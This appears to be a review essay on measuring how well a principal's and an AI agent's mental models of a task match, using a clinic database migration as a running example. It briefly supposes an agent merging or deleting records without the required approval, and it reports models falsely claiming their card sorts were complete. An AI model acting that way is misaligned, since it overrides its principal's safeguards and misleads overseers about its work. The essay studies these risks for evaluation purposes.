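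*Performance implications of leader briefings and team-interaction training for team adaptation* (Marks, Zaccaro and Mathieu, 2000) used such maps with 79 three-person teams of undergraduates in a tank simulation. Briefings from a leader and training in how to interact both affected the teams' mental models, which in turn improved their communication and performance. Marks and colleagues reported that mental models and communication predicted performance more strongly in novel conditions than in routine ones. This is encouraging for a method meant to warn about unexpected situations, although teammates in the study could talk to one another when something unexpected happened.

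Counting links has a serious weakness for a task with safeguards. The manager wants four steps at the clinic done in this order: log, ask, merge, and check the merged record. The table compares four orders the agent might give, by link count and by the surgical study's measure of how far each step is from its place in the manager's order.

| Agent's order | Links shared | Similarity of position | Asks before merging? |
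|---|---|---|---|
| log, ask, merge, check | 3 of 3 | 100% | Yes |
| merge, check, log, ask | 2 of 3 | 33% | No |
| log, merge, ask, check | 0 of 3 | 83% | No |
| ask, log, merge, check | 1 of 3 | 83% | Yes |

An agent that answers "merge, check, log, ask" shares two of the manager's three links, merge–check and log–ask. But it merges before asking anyone and before there is a log that could be used to reverse the merge. Scoring by position would catch this mistake, but it doesn't separate harmful swaps from harmless ones. An agent that swaps asking and merging scores 83%, the same as one that swaps logging and asking, which does no harm.

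The manager cares that logging and asking both come before merging, and can check the agent's sequence for that order. A similarity score is more useful for finding differences in parts of the task where the manager has no such rule in mind.

Putting steps in a single line can also impose an order where there isn't one. Logging, for instance, has to continue throughout the migration, so it has no single place in the line. *Evaluating shared mental model measures* gives this forced ordering as one possible reason its sequence maps agreed poorly with its similarity ratings. Momento avoids the problem by letting people place tasks side by side or discard tasks they think are unnecessary.

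### What leads to what

A causal map can help show what the agent meant when it rated asking and the deadline as related, because the map records the effect of asking on the deadline separately from the effect of the deadline on asking.

The students who played the flight game for *Evaluating shared mental model measures* filled in causal maps as grids. They rated the effect of each concept on every other concept from −3 (greatly decreases it) to +3 (greatly increases it), with 0 for no effect. A grid of eight concepts therefore requires 56 ratings.

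*Measuring Differences Between Cognitive Maps* (Langfield-Smith and Wirth, 1992) proposed ways to calculate how far apart two such maps are. The usual one is the distance ratio. The researcher adds up the differences between the two grids, ignoring their signs, and divides by the largest possible total. Two entries can differ by at most 6, so the largest possible total for 56 entries is 336. The ratio ranges from 0 for identical maps to 1 for maps that are as different as possible.

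Suppose the manager and the agent agree on all but two entries. For the effect of the deadline on asking, the manager enters 0 and the agent enters −3. For the effect of merging on asking, the manager enters +3, since more merges call for more approvals, and the agent enters 0. The distance ratio is 6/336, or about 0.02. By this measure, the two maps are almost identical, even though the agent believes time pressure is a reason to ask less and merging is no reason to ask more.

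The top of the scale is also misleading, because the ratio reaches 1 only if the two respondents give opposite extreme answers in every cell. Two people who filled in the grid at random would score about 0.38, so a manager would be wrong to read 0.38 as "mostly in agreement".

Completing the grid is also tedious. In *Causal Cognitive Mapping in the Organizational Strategy Field*, Hodgkinson, Maule and Bown compared judging causes pair by pair with drawing a map freehand. The pairwise method produced relatively elaborate maps, but participants found it harder, less engaging and less representative than freehand drawing. Some of the extra detail may come from having to judge relationships that people would not otherwise have thought to mention.

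### Whose concepts?

In all the clinic examples so far, the manager has supplied the concepts. In a free map, the respondent names the concepts and draws the links, and the researcher then codes the map so that it can be compared with someone else's.

A free map is the only way to find a goal that one party has never considered. For example, the old system might have a marker that stops appointment reminders from going to the families of patients who have died. The manager has handled complaints about such reminders and includes the marker in her map, but the agent has never considered it. The agent's map includes "leave out inactive patients", because a smaller database runs faster, and that goal has never occurred to the manager.

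Self-generated concepts are much harder to compare. Experts may share only part of their vocabulary, as Shaw and Gaines explain in *Comparing Conceptual Structures*. They may use different terms for one concept, as when the manager writes "sign-off" and the agent writes "approval". They may also use one term for different concepts, as when the manager uses "duplicate" for two records of the same patient and the agent uses it for any two records with the same name and date of birth. A coder who relied on the wording would miss both the agreement about approval and the disagreement about duplicates. Missing the disagreement could be dangerous if the clinic treats twins with similar names.

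The score depends on which goals the coder counts as matches. If the manager and the agent each name six goals and a strict coder finds three matches, they share three of nine distinct goals, or 0.33. If a more generous coder finds a fourth, they share four of eight, or 0.50. Markóczy and Goldberg (1995), in *A Method for Eliciting and Comparing Causal Maps*, argue that researchers can compare maps systematically only if they elicit everyone's beliefs by the same repeatable procedure. For example, a researcher might ask both parties to complete the sentence "The weekend will have gone well if…" ten times before drawing any maps.

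The two approaches can be combined. The manager and the agent could each write cards without seeing the other's, because an agent that had seen the manager's card about reminders could easily repeat it. They would then pool the cards and each sort the whole set. Pooling also makes omissions easier to interpret. An agent that doesn't list "keep bookings running" may not care about bookings, or may think the goal too obvious to mention. Where it puts the manager's card for that goal would give some indication of which.

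### When mapping changes the model

Drawing a concept map can change people's understanding of a task as well as record it. Santos, Uitdewilligen and colleagues (2021) used mapping to change understanding in *The Effect of a Concept Mapping Intervention on Shared Cognition*. They put 132 students in 44 teams of three, each with a fire commander, a police officer and a chemical expert, to manage simulated fires at the lowest cost. Each team worked through six ten-minute scenarios. After the second, 23 of the teams spent 20 minutes making a concept map. The members wrote the main actions and information they needed on sticky notes, explained them to one another, agreed on how they were related and arranged them on a board. Members of the other 21 teams solved crossword puzzles individually.

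From the fourth scenario onwards there were more fires than the teams could put out, so they had to choose which to fight. Average costs rose from about 5,900 to about 14,900. Teams that had drawn a map dropped in performance as much as the others, but they recovered faster in later scenarios. After the mapping, their members' mental models of the task had also become more similar and more accurate, compared with those of the crossword teams. Both changes statistically accounted for the faster recovery. In a further analysis, mapping helped a team recover only if it led to an accurate model.

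Twenty minutes of conversation about the task might have worked as well as making the map, since the crossword teams had no chance to discuss the task. The mapping teams had also agreed aloud on how related their concepts were, on a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers measured each member's mental model with ratings on the same scale, so some of the increase in similarity could come from members remembering what they had agreed. Remembering the ratings wouldn't explain why the mapping teams recovered faster.

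Showing people their differences doesn't always improve their models. In *Effectiveness of Mental Model-Based Training for Complex System Operators*, Lin, Bai and Hao gave 23 operators at a Chinese data centre two hours of training in which they compared their own networks of related faults with their team's and with an expert's. The operators later reported reflecting on their work more than 23 untrained colleagues did, but their models were no more accurate. The result is hard to interpret because the researchers used a different set of faults in the second test. Average similarity to the expert fell from nearly 0.4 to about 0.05 in both groups, which left little room to detect any effect of the training.

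If the clinic's manager and the agent draw a map together, the finished map can't be used to test whether they understood the task the same way beforehand. They would have to draw separate maps first, compare them, and then discuss the differences in a briefing. The fire teams' results suggest that the briefing might not help right away. Mapping helped those teams over several attempts at the changed task but had no detectable effect on the first, and the agent may get only one attempt at the 300 pairs of records.

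## Do these measures agree with one another and predict how teams work?

Comparing mental models before the weekend is worth the manager's time only if it reveals differences that affect the work. Measures of shared mental models are moderately good at predicting later behaviour or performance (predictive validity), but different measures of the same thing agree poorly with one another (convergent validity).

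### Twenty-three studies of teams

DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus combined the results of 23 studies, covering 1,511 groups, in a meta-analysis. They included only studies that compared team members with one another, and excluded those that compared members only with an expert. They analyzed team performance separately from team process, meaning how members coordinate, plan and back each other up.

| How researchers elicited the models | Correlation with team process | Correlation with performance |
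|---|---|---|
| Similarity ratings | 0.27 (6 samples, 271 teams) | 0.23 (9 samples, 483 teams) |
| Concept maps and card sorts | 0.17 (3 samples, 208 teams) | 0.31 (6 samples, 411 teams) |
| Questionnaires | −0.05 (5 samples, 302 teams) | 0.39 (6 samples, 566 teams) |
| All methods | 0.22 (17 samples, 1,238 teams) | 0.33 (19 samples, 1,363 teams) |

These figures include a correction for measurement error. Error in either measure weakens the correlation between them, so the correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the two reliabilities multiplied together:

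corrected r = observed r / √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

The overall correlation with performance was 0.29 before correction. The clinic's manager would be using the actual ratings, which contain errors, so this lower figure is closer to what she could expect.

Every method correlated positively with performance. Questionnaires, which record answers about the task but not how the parts fit together, correlated more strongly with performance than similarity ratings did, but less strongly with team process. The same contrast appears when the studies are grouped by whether they represented structure. Pathfinder networks correlated at 0.31 with both process and performance, while measures without structure correlated at 0.05 with process and 0.32 with performance.

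DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus conclude that the content of people's knowledge is enough to predict performance, but that only its structure predicts how they coordinate. This is plausible, because two people who both think every part of a job is important may both work hard at all of it, yet get in each other's way because they expect the parts to happen in a different order. If we accept this result, a plain questionnaire would suit the manager, who cares about the outcome and won't be coordinating with the agent while it works.

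The evidence is too thin to support that choice. Some of the figures come from only three samples, and some of the published intervals are misleadingly narrow. The interval for similarity ratings and team process runs from 0.27 to 0.27 because the six correlations varied no more than chance would produce, so the estimated variation between studies was zero. The average is still uncertain. With 271 teams, sampling error alone gives an ordinary 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.14 to 0.40. The equivalent for maps and sorts is about 0.03 to 0.31. These intervals overlap heavily, so the difference between the averages, 0.27 and 0.17, could easily be due to chance.

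The correlation for questionnaires is −0.05, but the estimated correlations for most settings range from −0.52 to 0.43, so agreement may have accompanied good coordination in some teams and bad coordination in others. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus warn against making fine comparisons between methods until there are more studies.

### What later meta-analyses add

Later meta-analyses include many more studies but don't compare elicitation methods. *The cognitive underpinnings of effective teamwork* (Mesmer-Magnus, Niler and colleagues, 2017) used 128 studies to update another 2010 meta-analysis, which also covered other kinds of team knowledge. Shared mental models, counting both similarity and accuracy, correlated at 0.39 with performance and 0.32 with process.

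One of their results supports the warning about fine comparisons. In the broader 2010 analysis, knowing who knows what predicted performance better than shared mental models did (0.44 versus 0.32). With about twice as many studies, shared mental models were the better predictor (0.39 versus 0.29). Each of the 2010 figures came from more than 25 samples, far more than any elicitation method had in the table above.

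Niler, Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues (2021) asked in *Conditioning team cognition* which kinds of team benefit most from shared knowledge. Across 107 studies and 7,778 teams, the overall correlation between team cognition and performance was 0.35, and in most settings it fell between 0.16 and 0.54. They expected shared knowledge to matter more when a team lacked other help, such as a clear leader or the chance to talk.

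The results for leadership fit this idea. The correlation was 0.35 in teams that largely managed themselves and 0.28 in teams with a clear leader. The clinic is more like a team with a clear leader, since the manager has the final say, but the agent can't consult her while she is asleep.

The results for timing don't support the hope that a shared model matters most when teammates can't talk. The correlation was 0.22 for teams whose members mostly worked at different times, compared with 0.36 for teams working at the same time. Only six samples came from teams working at different times, so the difference may disappear with more data. It is still relevant here, because an agent working overnight is an extreme case of working at a different time.

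### Matching a teammate and matching an expert

The manager sets the standard at the clinic, so comparing the agent with her is more like measuring accuracy against an expert than similarity between colleagues. Lim and Klein (2006), in *Team mental models and team performance*, measured both accuracy and similarity in 71 combat teams of the Singapore Armed Forces.

Each team had seven or eight soldiers and a leader. Ten weeks after the teams formed, everyone rated how related each pair of 14 statements about the team's tasks and equipment was, 91 pairs in all. They did the same for 14 statements about teamwork. Three army captains gave the expert ratings. Three weeks later, assessors scored each team on six exercises in the jungle, such as laying an ambush and evacuating casualties, so the study could test whether the earlier ratings predicted performance.

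| Mental model | Similarity between members and performance | Accuracy against the experts and performance |
|---|---|---|
| Of the task | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| Of teamwork | 0.21 | 0.23 |

The 0.42 is encouraging because it comes from comparing people's understanding of a task with the view of someone who sets the standard. However, accuracy isn't clearly the better predictor. In teams that matched the experts, members also tended to match each other (the two scores correlated at 0.57 for the task), and similarity became the stronger predictor once Lim and Klein allowed for differences between the three battalions. They had also expected similarity to help more when the shared model was accurate, but found no sign of this. Of the three earlier studies they describe, one found that accuracy predicted performance, one found that it didn't, and one found an effect only in combination with similarity.

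On average, two members of a team shared only about a fifth of the links in their task networks (a raw score of about 0.20), and most teams were close to that average. The three captains' networks, by contrast, had an average similarity of 0.71. A score of 0.20 might therefore be normal for recruits but alarming for experts. Nobody has established which standard would suit an agent, so the manager would have no obvious pass mark.

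### Ninety-six pairs and three measures

If several measures capture how alike two people's mental models are, a pair that scores high on one should score high on the others. *Evaluating shared mental model measures* tested this with the 96 pairs of students who played its flight game. Each student completed a sequence map, then similarity ratings, then a causal map.

The similarity ratings and the causal maps had a correlation of −0.26. The researchers expected it to be negative, because the score for causal maps rises with disagreement. They also expected it to be strong, but the two measures share only about 7% of their variation. The sequence maps did not correlate significantly with either.

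To get a larger sample, the researchers also paired every student with every student except their real partner, which made 18,240 pairs. These pairs had never played together, but two measures of similarity should agree about strangers too. The correlation between similarity ratings and causal maps was even weaker, at −0.16. Similarity ratings and sequence maps correlated at 0.05, which was statistically significant only because there were so many pairs.

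The three methods differ both in the questions people answer and in the formula that turns the answers into a score. To separate these effects, the researchers scored the similarity ratings with the causal-map formula and the causal maps with the ratings formula. Scores from two formulas applied to the same answers agreed much better than scores from one formula applied to answers to different questions. Pathfinder similarity and the plain correlation, also two formulas applied to the same answers, agreed at about 0.88 among 74 pairs of the Singapore soldiers.

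The manager's choice of question therefore matters more than her choice of index. Asking "which comes first?" instead of "how related are these?" would change her result more than choosing between a correlation and a distance ratio.

The agreement might also be weak because the students hadn't learned the game well enough to have a mental model of it. But only 12 of the 88 pairs with usable results crashed their planes, so most had learned at least the basics. Everyone completed the measures in the same order, with the most tedious one last, and the researchers think this may have made the measures appear to agree more than they really do.

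### An earthquake in a simulated city

Resick, Murase and colleagues (2010), in *Mental Model Metrics and Team Adaptability*, compared a different set of measures, including the priority rankings that a principal would most want. They had 56 teams of four students each run a city in the computer game SimCity. Each member managed one area, such as finance or public works, and the team's goal was to increase the city's population by making it a desirable place to live.

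Halfway through, a simulated newscast announced an earthquake. Until then, teams had done well by cutting taxes and funding public services. Now they had to build power plants, clear damaged land and build hospitals, or residents would leave in large numbers. Observers measured how fast each team adapted by timing how long it took to start on these three jobs.

The students judged ten decisions, such as "cut spending" and "build power/water plants", in three ways. They rated how related each pair was, ranked all ten by priority, and rated the importance of each one separately. Resick and colleagues scored each team's answers for similarity between members and for accuracy against three experts' answers.

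| Measures compared | Agreement on similarity | Agreement on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Networks and priority rankings | 0.42 | −0.05 |
| Networks and importance ratings | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| Priority rankings and importance ratings | 0.02 | 0.37 |

No two measures agreed well on both. A team's members could appear to agree when they ranked decisions but not when they rated each decision's importance, even though both methods measure which decisions members think matter most.

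Only the networks predicted how fast teams adapted or the city's final population. Teams with more accurate networks, meaning ones closer to the experts', adapted faster and kept more residents, while similarity between members' networks had no significant effect of its own. Accuracy helped adaptation most when members' networks differed, and made almost no difference when they were very similar.

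This result doesn't clearly show that the measures predict performance, because the students completed them after two of the three rounds that followed the earthquake. Teams that rebuilt the power plants early may have learned from doing so how power, hospitals and population depend on one another, so their better networks could be partly a result of adapting well. A manager who tests an agent before the weekend needs evidence from measures taken before the work, as they were in the Singapore study.

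The failure of priority rankings may not carry over to the clinic, where the ranking of approval and the deadline decides what happens to the 300 pairs of records. Resick and colleagues point out that their teams all had the same goal, and suggest that rankings might matter much more in a task such as a negotiation, where members have conflicting goals and must trade one issue off against another. The clinic's instructions conflict in a similar way, even though only one person gives them. There were also fewer teams with usable rankings (42) than with usable networks (56). This evidence doesn't justify discarding rankings, but it gives no reason to trust them either.

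### Poor measures or different kinds of knowledge?

The measures may agree only weakly because their scores are largely error, or because each is a reasonable measure of something different.

To illustrate the second reading, suppose the manager and the agent both rate "keep bookings running" and "finish by Monday" as closely related. In a sequence map, the manager might put bookings first, because patients will be calling from Saturday morning, while the agent puts them last. In a causal map, the manager might record that keeping bookings running slows the migration, while the agent records no effect. They would agree about relatedness but disagree about order and cause, and none of the measures would be at fault. *Evaluating shared mental model measures* leans towards this explanation. It suggests that similarity ratings may suit knowledge of facts and how they relate, while sequence maps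 may suit knowledge of how to carry out a procedure.

If similarity ratings and causal maps measured the same thing, and error alone reduced their correlation to 0.26 in magnitude, then only about a quarter of the variation in each set of scores could be real. That seems too low, at least for the similarity ratings, because they predicted how soldiers performed three weeks later, and scores that were mostly error would be unlikely to do that.

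But different kinds of knowledge can't easily explain why priority rankings and importance ratings correlated at only 0.02. Anyone who ranks hospitals above tax cuts should also rate hospitals as more important. The ratings may be a weak measure, because people can rate nearly everything as important, which leaves little variation to correlate. The way researchers asked also seems to have affected the scores a great deal. Similarity and accuracy correlated at 0.63 within the rankings and 0.62 within the importance ratings, both higher than any correlation between two different measures. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because members who all match the expert must also match each other.

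Both readings are probably right in part. Repeating each measure with the same people a few days later, which neither study did, would help to separate the two readings. If people gave much the same answers twice, error couldn't be the main reason the measures disagree.

Whichever interpretation is right, a good score on one measure is little evidence of a good score on another. The manager should pick the exercise that covers the decision she is worried about.

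### Asking people whether they agree

A quicker approach is to ask team members directly whether they understand the work in the same way. Van Rensburg, Santos and colleagues (2022), in *The Five-Factor Perceived Shared Mental Model Scale*, combined items from earlier questionnaires into a 20-item scale covering equipment, execution of the work, interaction, team composition and timing. It takes a few minutes, needs no task analysis and works for any kind of team, so researchers can use it to compare a surgical team with a sales team.

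These questionnaires measure perceived sharedness rather than the overlap itself, but perceptions can still matter. Van Rensburg, Santos and de Jong (2023), in *Sharing time and goals in dyads*, found that perceived similarity helped explain the link between how long two people had worked together and how well they performed. People who think they agree may be more willing to rely on one another.

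Van Rensburg and colleagues acknowledge that the scale can give a false indication of sharedness when people's perceptions are wrong, which is a serious weakness in a test used before deployment. On Friday afternoon, the manager and the agent might both strongly agree that they understand the task the same way, since neither has yet had a reason to think otherwise. A test would reveal the difference only if it asked about the duplicate records.

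### From many teams to one pair

A correlation of 0.33 describes a tendency across many teams. If similarity and performance both follow a bell curve and you pick two teams at random, the one whose members think more alike will perform better about 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A team whose members think more alike than those of 90% of other teams would still have about a one in three chance of performing below average.

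If the findings about people carry over to agents, a company that supplies agents to a thousand clinics could reasonably expect slightly better results, on average, from choosing agents whose answers match their managers' more closely. The clinic's manager is relying on one agent for one weekend, so a high score would give her only a small reason for optimism. It couldn't justify removing the backup or the rule about asking before deleting.

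These studies also measured a different outcome from the one she fears most. Performance usually meant an overall result, such as enemy planes shot down, assessors' ratings or the population of a city. By most of these standards, an agent would have performed very well if it had migrated 20,000 records correctly, on time and under budget, but deleted the only record of one patient's penicillin allergy.

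## Can an AI take these tests, and how closely do its answers match people's?

A language model can take all three kinds of test, because it can write ratings, sorts and maps as text. Interpreting the answers is harder, because they can depend on how the researcher asks, and because most studies have compared models with the average of a group of people, whereas the clinic's agent works for one manager.

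### Giving the exercises to a model

For similarity ratings, the researcher sends a prompt for each pair of concepts and asks for a number. In *A Flexible Method for Behaviorally Measuring Alignment Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Ogg, Bose and colleagues (2024) first explained what "related" meant. Two words could be related because they mean the same thing, one is a type or part of the other, or people use them together. This removes some ambiguity, but the list suits words better than tasks, so the clinic's manager would still need a narrower question.

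A card sort has to go into a single prompt, because the model needs the whole deck. Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic (2025), in *Card Sorting Simulator*, prompted models to return a table with a category name and a card on each line, then checked that every card appeared exactly once. They had to rerun about 17% of the prompts. The most common error was missing cards, and the output sometimes included a false statement that all the cards were there. Prompting a model to correct the mistake could create another, such as putting the missing card in a category by itself, so the researchers ran the original prompt again instead.

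Researchers can reasonably discard faulty runs when they want to predict how website users sort cards. The clinic's manager should keep them, because an agent that repeatedly leaves out the card "ask before deleting" may also delete without asking on Saturday night.

A model can produce a concept map by writing out a list of concepts and links. *DrawSim-PD* (2026), a system that produces practice material for science teachers, has GPT-4o write each map in JSON, a text format for structured data. A program checks the structure before drawing the map. There is less evidence on how good such maps are. In *Slides2MindMap* (2026), the best system for turning lecture slides into mind maps scored below human experts. This task tests how well a model organises material someone else has written. Nobody appears to have compared a model's map of a task with the map drawn by the person who assigned it.

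### What to keep fixed and what to vary

The manager first has to decide what she is testing. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026), which concerns models that judge answers, defines a test configuration by six components, including the exact version of the model, the instructions, the settings for generating text and the program that reads the answers. Changing any of them creates a new configuration. A result from the agent's underlying model therefore may not apply to the agent, which has its own instructions and tools. The model's name may not identify the exact version, because a company can update the model behind a name without notice.

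She also has to choose whether to ask all the questions in one conversation or start a new one for each. Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, tested 12 models on yes-or-no judgments about computer code, online comments and meals. The models saw each item either in a fresh conversation or after 5 to 50 earlier questions and answers. The earlier answers shifted the probability of a "no" by about five percentage points on average, and five had as much effect as fifty. The effect was about twice as large on items where the model was already uncertain.

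The shift doesn't always matter. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) put questions about healthcare decisions to 19 model configurations, both in one conversation and separately, and reached the same overall conclusions. But an average can stay the same while single answers change, and the manager cares about a few specific answers. An agent might be uncertain, for example, about whether to merge two records with different allergies. Temkit recommends starting a fresh conversation for each item, or mixing items that should get a "yes" with items that should get a "no".

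Separate conversations also keep an agent from seeing its earlier similarity ratings. If it could see them, it could make later ratings fit them, which would raise its coherence score.

Order matters less when each question has its own conversation, but the order of items within a question can still affect the answer. Ogg and colleagues presented each pair of words in both orders and shuffled the pairs for every run. Pairing the clinic's eight concepts in both orders would take 56 prompts. A researcher giving the agent a card sort can shuffle the deck between runs.

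Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Ogg and colleagues found that it made little difference to how well GPT-4 matched people on average, with a correlation of 0.687 at a temperature of 0.01 and 0.699 at 1.5. A lower temperature did make the answers more consistent from run to run, so the manager should test the agent at the temperature it will use over the weekend.

Repeating each question shows how much the answers vary. Ten repeats of the 56 prompts make 560 ratings, which would cost about nine cents at the prices Ogg and colleagues paid for GPT-4o (75 cents for 4,489 ratings). Adding the clinic's documents to every prompt would cost more. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out that repeats are samples from one model's range of outputs, not independent observations. Asking the agent ten times is therefore different from asking ten people.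 Hundreds of repeats could show very precisely how the agent answers, but they wouldn't make its answer more likely to be right.

Averaging the repeats can also hide occasional wrong answers. Suppose the card describes two records with different allergies, and the agent says "ask first" nine times out of ten and "do it without asking" once. Its usual answer is the one the manager wants, but if it decided each of the 300 pairs separately and acted as it answered, it would merge about 30 of them without asking.

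The last choice is whether the agent sees the task materials during the test. Kuric and colleagues gave models the welcome messages, instructions and recruitment criteria from real card sorts, and this made no difference to how well the models matched people. But that context seldom said anything about how the cards belonged together, and the manager's instructions do. If the agent sees those instructions, a good match might show only that it can repeat them, but without them the test measures what the agent would assume about any clinic. Running the test both ways would show how much the instructions change its answers.

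### Comparing a model with people

Ogg and colleagues compared the ratings using representational similarity analysis (RSA), which neuroscientists have used to compare how human and monkey brains respond to the same images. The researcher makes a grid for each respondent showing how different each pair of items is in that respondent's ratings, then correlates one respondent's grid with another's.

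This is almost the same as correlating two people's similarity ratings. The main difference is that Ogg and colleagues used the Spearman correlation, which replaces each number with its rank. For the six ratings by the clinic's manager and agent in the earlier example, the Spearman correlation is −0.29, compared with a Pearson correlation of −0.46. The Spearman correlation is closer to zero because ranks don't reflect the size of the gaps between ratings.

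RSA compares only the relationships among the items, so the two grids don't have to come from the same kind of data. It can also reveal differences that a direct comparison misses. *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026) had people and models rate sentences containing idioms, sarcasm and slang. The models matched people's ratings well, but agreement fell when the researchers compared the patterns of similarity between sentences in each set of ratings.

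### Sixty-seven words and eight people

Ogg and colleagues ran an early full test of similarity ratings with language models. They had the models rate all 2,211 pairs of 67 words for common things, such as "cow", "hammer" and "banana", which eight people had rated in an earlier experiment. In most runs, they told the model to imagine it was a participant with a particular name, such as Ms. Garcia, and they used 24 names to simulate 24 participants.

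| Comparison | Correlation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o's average and the average of the eight people | 0.74 with names, 0.76 without |
| One person and another | 0.36 to 0.65, median 0.50 |
| The closest match between one simulated participant and one person | 0.63 |

Averaging eight people's answers cancels out much of what is peculiar to each person, so the average is easier to match than any individual. The first two rows therefore don't show that GPT-4o is closer to people than they are to one another.

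A rough calculation shows how much easier. Suppose each person's ratings combine a part that everyone shares with a part of their own, and that the model has no information about anyone's own part. If two people correlate at ρ, and the model correlates at s with the shared part, then:

match with the average of eight people = s × √[8ρ / (1 + 7ρ)]

match with one person = s × √ρ

With ρ at 0.50, the first square root is 0.94 and the second is 0.71. GPT-4o's match of 0.74 with the average implies that s is about 0.79, so its match with a typical individual should be about 0.56, only slightly better than the 0.50 between two participants. Even a model that reproduced the shared part perfectly would reach only 0.71 with one person.

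If the same held at the clinic, the agent would understand the manager about as well as a stranger would. That might be enough for judging whether a cow is more like a goat or a hammer, but it may not be enough for handling her patients' records.

Some of what looks personal in people's ratings may be carelessness. Each person rated each pair only once, so we can't tell from the study whether a rating was a settled view or a careless one. The manager could rate her 28 pairs twice, a few days apart. If her two sets of ratings correlated at 0.80, it would be unreasonable to expect the agent's ratings to correlate with hers much more strongly than that.

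The simulated participants also varied too little. GPT-4o's runs agreed with one another much more than the eight people did, whichever name the model was given. Giving a model a name evidently doesn't make it answer from a distinct point of view, and leaving the names out slightly improved the match with the group.

### Twenty-eight real card sorts

Kuric and colleagues tested models on 28 open card sorts that professional designers had run, mostly to plan websites and other products. The sorts covered subjects such as finance, healthcare and online shopping, had a median of 34 cards, and involved 1,399 people in total. For each card sort, they combined the participants' groupings into one and compared it with the model's.

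Turning GPT-4o's grouping into the people's would have meant moving 11 to 12 cards on average. Its average adjusted Rand index was 0.42, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored slightly higher, at 0.48, the same as the clinic agent's score against its manager in the earlier example. That agent had filed "ask before deleting" under permissions, so a grouping that scores in this range can still contain a dangerous mistake.

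Some of the models' categories were too general. In a study about finance, the model put a large share of the cards under "Financial operations", while people divided them into smaller groups of operations they expected to find together. Others were too specific. The model grouped a few cards by a narrow feature they shared, while people spread them among groups based on how they would use them. The clinic agent's "record handling" pile may be a similar case.

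The models did better with fewer cards and simpler labels, which is mildly encouraging for a deck of eight. But the clinic's labels are simple only in wording. What "Protect personal data" requires, for example, depends on the law and on who works at the clinic.

Kuric and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to produce a separate sort for each participant, then combined these sorts the same way as the real ones. The adjusted Rand index fell to 0.10. In 5 of the 28 studies, all the simulated participants gave identical sorts, and in most of the others the sorts were too noisy to be useful. The model was much better at estimating a typical sort than at producing a believable set of individual sorts.

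### Can a model match one person if it knows more about them?

The models in these two studies had no information about individual participants. An agent with the manager's instructions and past decisions might do better. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, tested something similar by giving models a person's earlier survey answers and asking them to predict that person's answers to other questions.

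Across 17 tasks, the models' average accuracy was between 68% and 72%. They predicted the overall pattern of a person's answers fairly well, including which items the person would rate higher. But on any single item, the correlation between predicted and actual answers was usually below 0.30, and for about half the tasks it was no better than a random baseline. A model can get the overall pattern right using only information about what most people think, but it needs information about the individual to predict who will differ from the majority on a given question.

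Zhang and Ma had models predict people's answers to a personality questionnaire. Giving the models a person's earlier answers related to personality worked nearly as well as giving them everything known about the person, while age, sex and similar details helped much less. If this carries over to the clinic, the agent would learn more from a few examples of how the manager has handled duplicate records than from her job title and years of experience.

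Models also differ from individual people in the goals they choose. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) compared people and models that chose their own goals while learning. Every model differed more from the person most like it than people differed from the person most like them.

### Answering when asked and thinking of it unasked

The rating and sorting exercises give the model a list of concepts. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) instead asked 21 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to come up with their own four properties or associations for each of 293 abstract nouns, such as "justice". They sorted the responses into four kinds, such as physical experiences and emotions, and compared how often models and people gave each kind for each word. In a separate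 experiment, the models rated 751 nouns on 14 named dimensions, including emotion, morality and time.

| Task | Best model's correlation with people | Estimated correlation between two groups of people |
|---|---|---|
| Rating words on named dimensions | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| Listing properties freely | 0.38 | 0.97 |

When asked, the models could rate how strongly a word related to emotion, but they rarely mentioned emotion unprompted. About a third of people's responses concerned emotions and other internal states, compared with 14% or less for the three models named above. Larger models did better on the ratings but not on the free lists.

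The same pattern would matter a lot at the clinic, because the agent is reminded to ask before deleting during the rating exercise but has to think of that unprompted on Saturday night. The manager should therefore ask the agent for a free list or map of the task before showing it any of her concepts, and check whether approval appears.

This gap may not carry over to practical tasks. Models have no bodies or childhood memories, so it isn't surprising that they describe justice differently from people, and a model that leaves out an emotional association won't necessarily leave out a safeguard. An agent might list the steps of a data migration much as an engineer would. Still, the result shows that good ratings are weak evidence about what a model will mention on its own.

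### Do larger models come closer?

The models in many of these studies are old, so the exact scores may be out of date. *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (Hong, Shao and Feng, 2026) compared five models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, with 20 people. Each rated 766 words from spoken Mandarin stories on ten dimensions. The researchers used a separate request for each word, repeated the procedure five times and averaged the results.

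Larger models organised the dimensions more like people did. They also came closer to people on most individual dimensions, but the trend was not significant for emotion or animacy (how alive something seems). The ordering by size relies on outside estimates, and all four other models did better than GPT-3.5, so that one weak model may account for much of the trend. It would be risky for a manager who finds a difference to assume that the next model will fix it.

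The evidence from word associations is less favourable, though it comes from small models. Zhang and Ma built networks from the words that people and three models gave when prompted about personality, stereotypes and morality. The networks had a similar shape, with tight clusters joined by short paths, but people and models had fewer than half of their words in common. A test that compared only the networks' shape would not have detected this difference. The clinic's manager should check which concepts the agent's map contains before she looks at any score for its structure.

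### Whose view is the model giving?

Most of this research uses common words or the contents of websites. Models learn from text that people wrote, so we should expect them to agree with people about such things. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) describes a study by Du and colleagues in which people and two older models chose the odd one out from sets of common objects. Across 4.7 million judgments, the dimensions behind the models' choices closely resembled those behind people's. That is impressive, but people have written plenty about how common objects compare. There is no text about how this manager weighs a late opening against an unchecked merge unless she has written it down.

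Agreement between models is weak evidence that their answers match people's. *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025) found that different models agreed with one another about emotions more than random groups of people did, and Chlapanis and colleagues found the same pattern in the properties that models listed. If the manager asked another company's model to check the agent's sort, the two models might agree because they learned from similar text.

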